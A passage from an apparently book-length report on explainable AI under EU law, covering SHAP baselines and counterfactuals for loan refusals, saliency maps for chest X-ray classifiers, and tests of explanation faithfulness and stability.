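The US rules on refusal notices describe some methods for choosing which reasons to give, including comparing the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. The EU provisions don't name a comparison group. A bank required to state the "main elements" of a decision under Article 86 of the AI Act can therefore change which element comes first by changing the comparison group, without saying anything false about the model.

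Attribution scores also depend on how the bank groups values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lending model turns down. Age gets considerable weight if the explanation uses her exact age, because 30 is low and uncommon in the data, but less if it uses the band "under 50", which covers most people. If Ann suspected age discrimination, the second explanation would give her less reason to complain.

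### Weight for inputs the model never uses

To estimate what the model would do without a given input, the software replaces that input with values from reference cases and averages the results. A further problem is how to choose those values. The software can draw them independently of the applicant's other inputs, or it can preserve correlations by drawing them only from people who resemble her.

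Choosing input values independently can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's output for such a person may be meaningless, because its training data included no one like that. Choosing values that preserve the correlations between inputs avoids this problem, but it can assign weight to an input that the model does not use.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that returns its first input, x₁, and does not use its second, x₂. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1, which leaves the 0.5 above the average to divide between the two inputs.

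- **Independent values:** Knowing x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.
- **Respecting correlations:** Someone who knows only x₂ can infer x₁, so revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Revealing it second adds nothing. On average x₂ gets 0.25, the same as x₁.

This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom. The axiom applies to v, and v depends on x₂ here even though the model does not.

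If x₁ were a postcode and x₂ the applicant's nationality, an explanation that accounts for correlations would attribute half of the effect to nationality, which the model does not use.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the version that accounts for correlations still gave those inputs weight. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years. The model did not use body mass index, which still received weight because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

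Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. Independent values are "true to the model", while the alternative is "true to the data". They favour independent values for loans and tested this on records from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each method, then replaced the inputs with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking based on independent values.

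This result was almost guaranteed, however, because the model was linear. For a linear model, the independent method ranks inputs by exactly how much the output changes when each one is set to its average. The result also shows little about what borrowers could do, since few people can move their income to the average.

If the legal texts require an explanation to describe the principles "actually applied", it should not name an input that the bank never applied. The US rules are more explicit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they require that the reasons for a refusal "relate only to those factors actually scored".

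A regulator may still want the version that accounts for correlations. Chen and colleagues note that it can help detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers removed, although simpler checks of correlation can do this too. The weight on nationality would mislead the applicant about how the bank computed her score, but it would help the regulator see that the postcode acts as a stand-in for nationality.

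The name "SHAP" doesn't specify which version a bank used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP to account for correlations between inputs, but approximated it by assuming independence because the exact version is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition wrong. They also mention that the SHAP software for tree models had since changed its approach. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still calls the version that respects correlations "standard". A provider that documents its explanation function should therefore record the filling-in method, the reference cases and the software version, because nobody can interpret the numbers later without them.

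### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a different kind of explanation. It gives the variable values that led to a system's score, and the score the system would have returned if those values had been different and everything else the same. In the paper's example, an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have got it with an income of £45,000.

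Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set three aims for explanations: to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result. Wachter and Mittelstadt saw no right to an explanation in the GDPR, so the three presented counterfactuals as something companies could offer voluntarily, without disclosing how their models work. The CJEU's remark in *Dun & Bradstreet* has since given counterfactual explanations some legal support.

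To find a counterfactual, software searches for changed data x′ that bring the model's output f(x′) close to the desired output y′ while staying close to the person's real data x. It minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The function d measures the distance between the real and the changed data. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by how much that input typically varies. This makes changes in income and in years of employment comparable, and it favours answers that change only a few inputs.

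For the refused applicant, the possible changes are easy to list.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income | 500 | Refusal |
| Direct debit | 520 | Approval |
| Sufficient income and direct debit | 560 | Approval |
| No past arrears | 600 | Approval |

Setting up a direct debit would have been enough, although its attribution was the smallest under the baseline (1, 0, 0) and zero under (1, 0, 1). Sufficient income had a larger attribution under both baselines but would not have been enough.

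Income never affects this bank's decisions. The bank refuses only two of the eight possible combinations of inputs, those with past arrears and no direct debit. The attributions do not show this because they explain the score without considering the pass mark. If the bank lowered the pass mark from 510 to 500, any applicant with sufficient income would be approved, but every attribution would stay the same.

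*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this point in general. An input can have a large weight in a prediction and no effect on the decision, and a list of weights doesn't tell people whether they would need to change one input or several. The paper defines an explanation as a set of inputs that reverses the decision if all of them change, but not if only some of them do. This example has two such sets, the arrears alone and the direct debit alone.

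A bank could reduce the conflict by applying the Shapley formula to the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), income gets 0, and arrears and the missing direct debit get −½ each. These values are closer to how the bank decides, but they still depend on the baseline. With (1, 0, 1), the missing direct debit gets 0 again.

Counterfactuals can leave out factors that counted against the applicant. Neither of the two sets includes income, so a bank that sent only counterfactuals wouldn't tell her that insufficient income lowered her score by 40 points. Correcting a mistake in her recorded income wouldn't have changed this decision, but it could affect her interest rate if the bank also uses the score to set rates.

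### Where counterfactual advice goes wrong

#### Many correct answers

The short formula allows three changes that lead to approval, and a model with 40 inputs may allow thousands. The software chooses among them by distance, so the distance measure determines the advice.

Wachter and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts the first-year grades of law students from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. A search using a simple distance measure returned values such as 0.3 for race, which could only be 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting for the different scales of the inputs brought the grades back into a normal range.

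The experiment also revealed discrimination, because the software's counterfactuals changed Black students' race to white. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since each counterfactual reveals only some of what the decision depended on. An applicant who is told about the direct debit therefore can't infer that the bank ignored her nationality.

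They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This would help applicants, but a bank would still have to decide which ones and how many.

#### Changes that nobody can make

The statement that the applicant would have got the loan without her past arrears gives her no useful advice for her next application, because she can't undo them. It does let her object if the bank recorded the arrears by mistake.

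Feature attributions have the same problem. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, examined a model trained on a public credit dataset. For one person who was refused, the four inputs with the largest SHAP scores were useless as advice, because some, like age, can't be changed by choice and no change to the others would have led to approval. Only monthly income and the number of credit lines could have reversed the decision, and neither was among the four.

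Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to a single input that lead to approval. In the worked example, the direct debit would score 1, and income and past arrears would score 0. If every input scores 0, the person either needs to change several things at once or can't get approval at all. They illustrate the second possibility with a model that refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Telling a 65-year-old to save more would give them false hope, and a regulator would want to know about such a model.

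Changing one input can also cause another to change, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring this. Under the 100-point scorecard from the first section, a sufficient income is worth 40 points, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn it loses the 20 points for two years in the same job. A counterfactual that holds everything else constant would show a gain of 40 points, when she would actually gain 20. Cheon and colleagues' method can include such links in the feasible changes, but someone has to specify them first.

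#### Advice that expires

Wachter and colleagues tied their third aim to the "current" model. Suppose the applicant sets up a direct debit and applies again six months later. By then the bank has retrained its model, and past arrears lower a score by 100 points instead of 80. She scores 500 and the bank refuses her again, although the original statement was correct. The bank would also have refused her if it had kept the old model but raised the pass mark to 530.

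The GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of the decision the bank made, and that right doesn't oblige the bank to keep its model unchanged. The bank could at least date the statement and say that the model may change. It could also promise to honour the advice for a few months, which would cost it something but make the explanation much more useful.

### Which legal questions the methods answer

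An attribution shows how much each input contributed to the difference between a given score and a baseline. A counterfactual describes a change in the data that would have produced a different decision. The legal provisions require more than this information, and their requirements differ from one another.

| Legal demand | What an attribution adds | What a counterfactual adds | What remains open |
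|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure and principles actually applied | Which inputs lowered the score, and by how much | How different data would have changed the result | Why these data predict repayment |
| AI Act, Article 13: interpret the output and use it appropriately | Which entries staff should check first | How close the case is to the threshold | When the score is unreliable |
| AI Act, Article 86: role of the system and main elements of the decision | The main inputs behind the score | Which inputs could have reversed the decision, if it followed from the score | How staff used the score |
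| Consumer credit directive: logic and risks of the processing | Part of the logic | Part of the logic | The risks |
| Platform work directive: reasons for a decision | The inputs behind a fraud score, for example | What would have kept the score below the limit | Whether the worker did what the platform suspects |

The Wiesbaden court's SCHUFA ruling comes closest to requiring both methods. SCHUFA could rank the factors by their attribution scores and use counterfactuals to show how changes in the data would alter the credit score. The court set no baseline for the ranking, so SCHUFA would have to choose one and should disclose it.

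The court also wants SCHUFA to explain why the data it uses predict repayment, which neither method does. Sudjianto and Burakov address a similar question by trying to measure how much an input adds to the prediction once the rest of the record is known. If similar applicants default 10% of the time, and adding a person's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, then her credit use supplied information that the rest of her record did not.

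The two measures can differ. In their simulation, outstanding instalment debt looked like a strong predictor by itself, with an information value (a measure from credit scoring) of 0.68, but it added only 0.01 once the model had all the other data about the applicants. A model can still give such an input considerable weight, so an applicant could receive a correct attribution for an input that adds almost no information about her risk.

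Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank the methods for each provision. For Article 86, they concluded that explanations should be faithful, stable and short. SHAP ranked highest, scoring 0.80 out of 1. They gave it full marks both for naming every influential input and for naming no others, while LIME received 2 out of 5 on each criterion. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, received 1 out of 5 for stability because repeated runs can give different answers.

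The scores are the researchers' own judgements, informed by the literature. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft the scores, then revised every one. They warn that the results don't prove compliance.

The worked example makes it hard to justify giving SHAP full marks. Under the baseline (1, 0, 1), exact Shapley values omit the direct debit, even though it could have reversed the decision. If the software accounts for correlations between inputs, SHAP can also attribute influence to inputs that the model never uses. It would make more sense to score SHAP together with a particular baseline and filling-in method, because a bank has to choose both before it can calculate any SHAP values.

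For the short formula in this section, the bank needs neither attributions nor counterfactuals. It could write, "You scored 460, and we lend from 510. Insufficient income cost you 40 points and past arrears 80. Because of the arrears, not having a direct debit cost you another 60. With a direct debit you would have scored 520." This explanation names all the data, gives the joint penalty as a single figure and shows the applicant what would have helped. A model with several hundred trees may contain thousands of such joint effects, and the bank couldn't list them all in a letter. It then has to rely on attributions and counterfactuals, which the applicant can't check against a formula.

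## What saliency maps show

A loan application has a few dozen named inputs, so its attribution can be shown as a list. An X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 inputs, and the brightness of any one pixel means nothing to a reader. Engineers therefore draw the attribution as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. Software that detects disease in chest X-rays can show such a map beside each finding so that a radiologist might notice if the finding is based on the wrong part of the image.

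### How three of the maps work

The simplest map is the plain gradient. For every pixel, the software computes how fast the score S for a diagnosis would change if that pixel in the image x became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Many programs then drop the sign, so a pixel that stands out on the map may either raise or lower the score.

The gradient can also be zero for a pixel that affects the score. Suppose a model's score for fluid around the lung depends only on the brightness x of one pixel, with S = min(2x, 1). The score rises until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. In an image where x is 0.8, the gradient is 0 and the map is blank, although this pixel alone produced the score.

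Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image turns into the X-ray. In the example, the pixel's brightness reaches 0.5 when α is 0.625. The gradient is 2 before that point and 0 after it, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying this average by 0.8 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between the scores of the real image and the baseline. For differentiable models, the attributions of all pixels add up to that difference, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains.

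As with loans, an input that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even if the model relies on its darkness. This is a problem when explaining a diagnosis of a collapsed lung, which shows up on an X-ray partly as an area that is too dark.

The third method, *Grad-CAM* (2016), doesn't work on pixels. A convolutional network converts an image into coarser and coarser grids of features, and Grad-CAM uses the last of these. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the steps for a network whose last grid has 10 by 10 cells, each with 1,024 numbers called channels:

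1. Compute the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to each channel in every cell, and average it over the grid. This average is the channel's weight.
2. In each cell, multiply every channel by its weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative sums to zero.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray.

With only two channels, weighted 2 and −1, a cell with the values 3 and 1 would get 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and appear bright. A cell with the values 1 and 4 would get −2, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The map therefore does not show evidence against the diagnosis. It is also coarse, because each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and its channels can depend on pixels further away.

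| Map | What a bright region means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A small change in brightness there would change the score a lot | Pixels that already have their full effect stay dark |
| Integrated gradients | Those pixels account for much of the difference from the baseline's score | Pixels that match the baseline get zero |
| Grad-CAM | Features in that part of the grid raised the score | Evidence against the diagnosis disappears |

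A bright region doesn't show what the model detected there or why that affected the output. For example, many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. A model that had learned to recognise drains could produce a map highlighting the correct side of the chest, just like a model that had learned to recognise the disease. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that its method does not address "the logic employed by the network".

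### The sanity checks of 2018

A saliency map can look convincing even if it barely depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This destroys what the model learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change a great deal.

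The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method is a variant of the gradient that gives sharper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the integrated gradients map, but the map's pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original map almost immediately. The bird stayed visible partly because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible whatever the model does.

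In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a model can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer might have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

#### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the failures may come from the images. If a picture contains only a digit, the maps of a trained and an untrained model may both highlight it. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name the object from one group and ignore the other. On this task, guided backpropagation also passed the sanity check. Its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained model, but both objects for the untrained ones.

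Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with these checks. Noisy maps score better on the usual measure of similarity between maps, so a method that produced random speckles would get an excellent score. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake in an image, it still cannot affect the model's output after the upper layers are randomised, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant.

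Binder and colleagues also covered parts of the images and measured how well the maps predicted the change in the model's output. On this test, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of these researchers had helped to invent, also did better than those two methods.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that noise no longer improves a method's score. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The second version measures how much more disordered a map becomes once all the network's weights are random, instead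 of comparing maps.

The critics accept that a map should depend on the model, but they dispute whether the 2018 test can rank methods or rule one out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Passing them establishes very little, but a manufacturer of medical software should still run them, since a map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized is useless to a doctor.

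### Where the maps point on chest X-rays

Researchers can compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline of disease on an X-ray. Adriel Saporta and colleagues made this comparison for seven saliency methods in a 2022 study, described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. They used X-rays from Stanford Hospital, 234 for validation and 668 for testing, on which radiologists had outlined up to ten kinds of findings. Other radiologists independently marked the test images so that the comparison could account for disagreement between experts.

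The researchers measured how much each map overlapped the outline and how often the map's brightest point fell inside the outline (the hit rate). Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 of the Stanford findings. Radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888, while Grad-CAM reached 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Across the study's hospitals, the results depended heavily on the disease. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at one hospital and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at another. An enlarged heart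 is easy to locate because it is big and near the middle of the image.

Results for other scans vary even more. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. In contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung images. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on published results for Grad-CAM and has to test its own model's maps on the scans the model is meant for.

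#### Pointing at the disease and relying on it

Even a perfect hit rate would only show that the map agrees with radiologists. A map should show what the model relied on, which may not be the disease. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a well-known collection of brain scans in which other researchers could predict the type of tumour from data outside the tumour. If a model uses such clues, a map that points away from the tumour may be more accurate than one that points to it.

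To find out what a model relies on, researchers can cover parts of the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered each in turn with the image's average grey, and recorded how much the model's score changed. The study compared these changes with Grad-CAM-type maps for 984 marked findings. The rank correlation was about 0.20 for one network and 0.14 for another, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. The test is imperfect because covering a square creates an image unlike any X-ray, but correlations this low make it hard to describe the maps as a record of what mattered to the model's score.

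Saliency maps may be less reliable for models that discuss images in words than for ordinary image classifiers. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checked maps for overlap with marked boxes, agreement with radiologists' outlines, and the effect of covering the areas the maps highlighted. Every medical vision-language model it tested failed at least one of these checks, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

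### The right region and the wrong diagnosis

Suppose a model reports fluid at the bottom of the left lung in two patients. The first has fluid there, but the second has an old scar that looks similar on an X-ray. In both cases, the Grad-CAM map highlights the bottom of the left lung, where a radiologist would look for fluid.

The second map correctly shows where the scar produced features that the model associates with fluid. The mistake was to treat those features as fluid, and the map contains no information about that.

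For many convolutional networks, this follows from the arithmetic. If the network averages its last grid and feeds the result into a linear formula, then before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map M satisfies

Σ M(u, v) = H · W · (z − b)

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, z is the score for the diagnosis and b is a constant. On a grid of 10 by 10, a score 2 points above the constant always comes with a map that adds up to 200, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The map spreads the score over the image, so it can't serve as a second opinion on the score.

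Saliency maps could still help identify wrong findings if the areas they highlighted for those findings tended to be in odd places, such as the edge of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model. They trained both models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so a way to spot errors would have been valuable.

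For each map they measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the chest contains 90% of the heat and takes up 60% of the image, the value is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. They then measured how well this value and the model's confidence each separated correct findings from wrong ones. Confidence here means how far the model's score was from the threshold for reporting a finding. The figures below, for the convolutional network, give the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

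| Hospital | Heat on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map helped slightly to detect errors in Hanoi, but confidence was better there too. Adding the map to other measures of confidence hardly helped. With a rule fitted at NIH, it never improved error detection by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the margin of error, and in Hanoi it made detection worse. At the same level of confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, and a hospital couldn't know in advance which pattern applied to it.

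Both models had passed a version of the 2018 sanity check, in which their maps changed completely when the researchers randomised the final layer. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they still did not reliably indicate errors.

The measure in this experiment is crude because it counts highlighting on the wrong lung as highlighting on the chest. A radiologist would notice that error, but no radiologists took part in the test. Still, a radiologist couldn't safely reject every finding whose map missed the right spot, because correct findings can also have misplaced maps. At Stanford, when the convolutional network correctly reported a finding that radiologists had outlined, the map's brightest point was outside the outline in about 31% of cases.

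A different design could make the map exact. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that classifies patches of the image separately and combines the results, so the map is part of the computation. But the map would still highlight the patch with the scar, and the radiologist would have to work out that it was a scar.

### Finding errors during development

Saliency maps have a better record as a tool for developers. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported on a network they had trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images, so the network could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. Heat maps highlighted the corners of some X-rays, where technicians place small metal markers that differ between hospitals. The researchers then trained a network to identify the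 hospital, which it did almost perfectly.

A saliency map gives a developer only an idea, which she can check by other means. If the map highlights a marker on an X-ray, she can cover the marker and run the model again, or test the model on X-rays from another hospital. If half the maps are misleading, she loses some time. A patient has one map for one diagnosis and no access to the model, so she can't find out whether her map is misleading. She wants to know whether the shadow on her lung is cancer, whereas the developer wants to know what the model tends to get wrong.

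Saliency maps are more useful for raising suspicion of shortcuts than for ruling them out. A map that highlights a hospital marker is a good reason to investigate. But a model whose map highlights the lung may still rely on a shortcut, such as the image's overall contrast, which varies between X-ray machines and has no particular location. Developers can also train a model so that its maps highlight the disease, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* warns against taking the better-looking maps as evidence that the model now relies on the disease.

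### What EU law asks of diagnostic software

Software that helps doctors diagnose disease is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745. It normally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it before it goes on sale. This assessment requirement usually makes it a high-risk AI system, although the AI Act doesn't change its device class (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2026).

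The device regulation already applies, while Article 13 of the AI Act will cover new devices of this kind from August 2028. The regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about a device's performance and remaining risks and to support their claims with clinical evidence, though not to explain individual outputs. It also bars them from claiming that the device has properties it lacks.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6*, published on 19 June 2025, answers common questions about how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of national experts, issued it jointly with the board that coordinates the AI Act. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance says that the rules together ensure that AI medical devices are designed, documented and used in a transparent and explainable manner, and it recommends a single technical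 file for both. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices* says the AI Act's transparency duties reinforce those in the device rules.

The guidance's term "explainable" goes further than the wording of Article 13, but the guidance isn't binding. It also predates the 2026 amendment, so manufacturers should take the dates from the amended Act.

Neither law mentions heat maps. A radiologist can usually check a finding such as fluid on the X-ray herself, so good documentation may satisfy Article 13 without a map. This argument is weaker for software that predicts something she can't see, such as the risk of cancer in five years' time. But a map helps least in that case, because she has nothing to compare the region it highlights with.

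A heat map alone would not be enough either. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42% of cases of fluid in lung tissue at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, where its threshold no longer suited the images. A hospital needs to know that it must adjust the threshold on its own X-rays before relying on the software, but heat maps of the findings the model reports would not reveal the ones it misses.

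If a manufacturer includes a saliency map, the AI Act will require the instructions to describe it correctly. The statement "The heat map shows why the system made this diagnosis" would be hard to defend. A safer text would be "Bright areas show where the system found features that raised its score. Maps for wrong findings often look like maps for correct ones, so do not use the map to confirm a finding." The medical device regulation already requires clinical evidence if a manufacturer advertises the map as a way for doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

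## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A bank's list of the factors behind a refusal, or the heat map a manufacturer puts next to a diagnosis, may be easy to read and still not match what the model computed. The CJEU made this a legal problem in *Dun & Bradstreet* by requiring a controller to describe the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's actual computation. It is stable if repeated runs, or very similar inputs, give similar explanations. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues propose six requirements for explanations under the AI Act and consider faithfulness essential for every use. They add that an explanation covering only part of a model's behaviour can count as unfaithful to the rest. By that standard, almost any explanatory letter a layperson can understand is somewhat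 unfaithful, because it has to leave things out.

### Measuring faithfulness

A common measure is the deletion test, which Chen and colleagues used on the LendingClub loans. The tester replaces the applicant's inputs with reference values, starting with those ranked highest in the explanation. If the ranking is good, the model's output should change quickly.

The loan formula from the section on attribution scores, 600 + 40·I − 80·A − 60·A·D, shows how this works. The refused applicant has insufficient income, past arrears and no direct debit, so she scores 460 points. Her Shapley values, measured against someone with sufficient income, no arrears and a direct debit, rank arrears first, income second and the direct debit last. The table shows her score after one, two and three replacements, both in that order and in one that starts with the direct debit.

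| Order of replacement | Reference applicant without arrears | Reference applicant with arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears, income, direct debit | 600, 640, 640 | 460, 500, 560 |
| Direct debit, arrears, income | 520, 600, 640 | 520, 520, 560 |

The Shapley ranking does better in the first column and worse in the second, where replacing one record of arrears with another has no effect. A provider can therefore improve its test result by using the same baseline for the test and the attribution.

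Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose logic they know. If the model ignores an applicant's postcode but the explanation gives it weight, the method is wrong, or it measures something other than how the model uses its inputs. These tests can reveal a bad method, but a method that explains a three-line rule correctly may still fail on a model made of several hundred decision trees.

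Even complete knowledge of a model does not always determine how much each factor contributed to the result. In the loan formula, arrears alone subtract 80 points, and arrears combined with a missing direct debit subtract another 60. The formula does not determine how many of those 60 points to attribute to the arrears. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make this point about complex models in general in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They compare choosing between two explanations to choosing between two ways of sorting the same data into groups, where neither has to be the correct one.

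Judging an explanation by how plausible it looks is no substitute for checking it against a ground truth. Bordt and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same breast cancer data, one with the original labels (96% accuracy) and one with random labels (36% accuracy). The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

Still, some statements about a model are either true or false. For example, anyone who can run the model can check the claim "With a direct debit you would have scored 520."

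### Measuring stability

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can give different numbers. A provider can run the method 20 times and count how often the same factor comes first. Larger samples reduce the variation. Fixing the random seed removes it, but only because the software then repeats the same sampling error.

Comparing the explanations given to similar applicants is harder to interpret. If a model treats people under 25 differently, a method that gives a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old the same explanation is unfaithful. Explanations can also be perfectly stable but worthless, for example if the bank tells everyone that their income was too low.

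Explanations may also change when a bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Across 20 retrainings on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

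They also proved that a more sophisticated method cannot avoid this. If one model relies more on the first input and an equally accurate model relies more on the second, a ranking must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, unless it reports a tie. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and produces ties where the inputs are interchangeable.

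The average is useful to a developer who wants to know which inputs matter for the task, but less useful to a refused applicant, because the bank applied one model to her, not the average of 25. The theorem also concerns the overall importance of inputs rather than their effect on one person's score. In a letter to an applicant, it is more practical to name income and the debt ratio together if their order depends on a random seed.

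### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models and methods, attributions may be no better than random guessing for predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the model's output. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros, for example, may not be able to use the attribution for income to tell whether earning slightly more would raise her score.

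The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, whenever a model merely adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as proving that the two properties cannot coexist, which is wrong.)

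Here are three models that use only income, with a baseline of 60,000 euros:

| Model | Score at 30,000 | Score at 35,000 | Score at 60,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 510 | 560 | −60 |
| B | 500 | 490 | 560 | −60 |
| C | 500 | 510 | 440 | +60 |

Her attribution is the same under models A and B, although a raise of 5,000 euros would help her under A and hurt her under B. The raise would have the same effect under models A and C, but her attributions under those two models have opposite signs.

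The general proof builds such models to order:

1. Choose how the model behaves close to the applicant, for example a score that rises with income.
2. Keep that part fixed and bend the model further away, until the difference between her score and the baseline's average equals any number you like.
3. Let the model ignore every other input. Linearity and completeness then give those inputs zero, so the whole difference goes to income.
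4. Do the same for a score that falls with income, and aim for the same number. The attribution now fits both models, so it can't show which of them the bank uses.

In the worst case, the sensitivity and specificity of answers inferred from the attribution add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin (0.5 for each).

#### The assumptions

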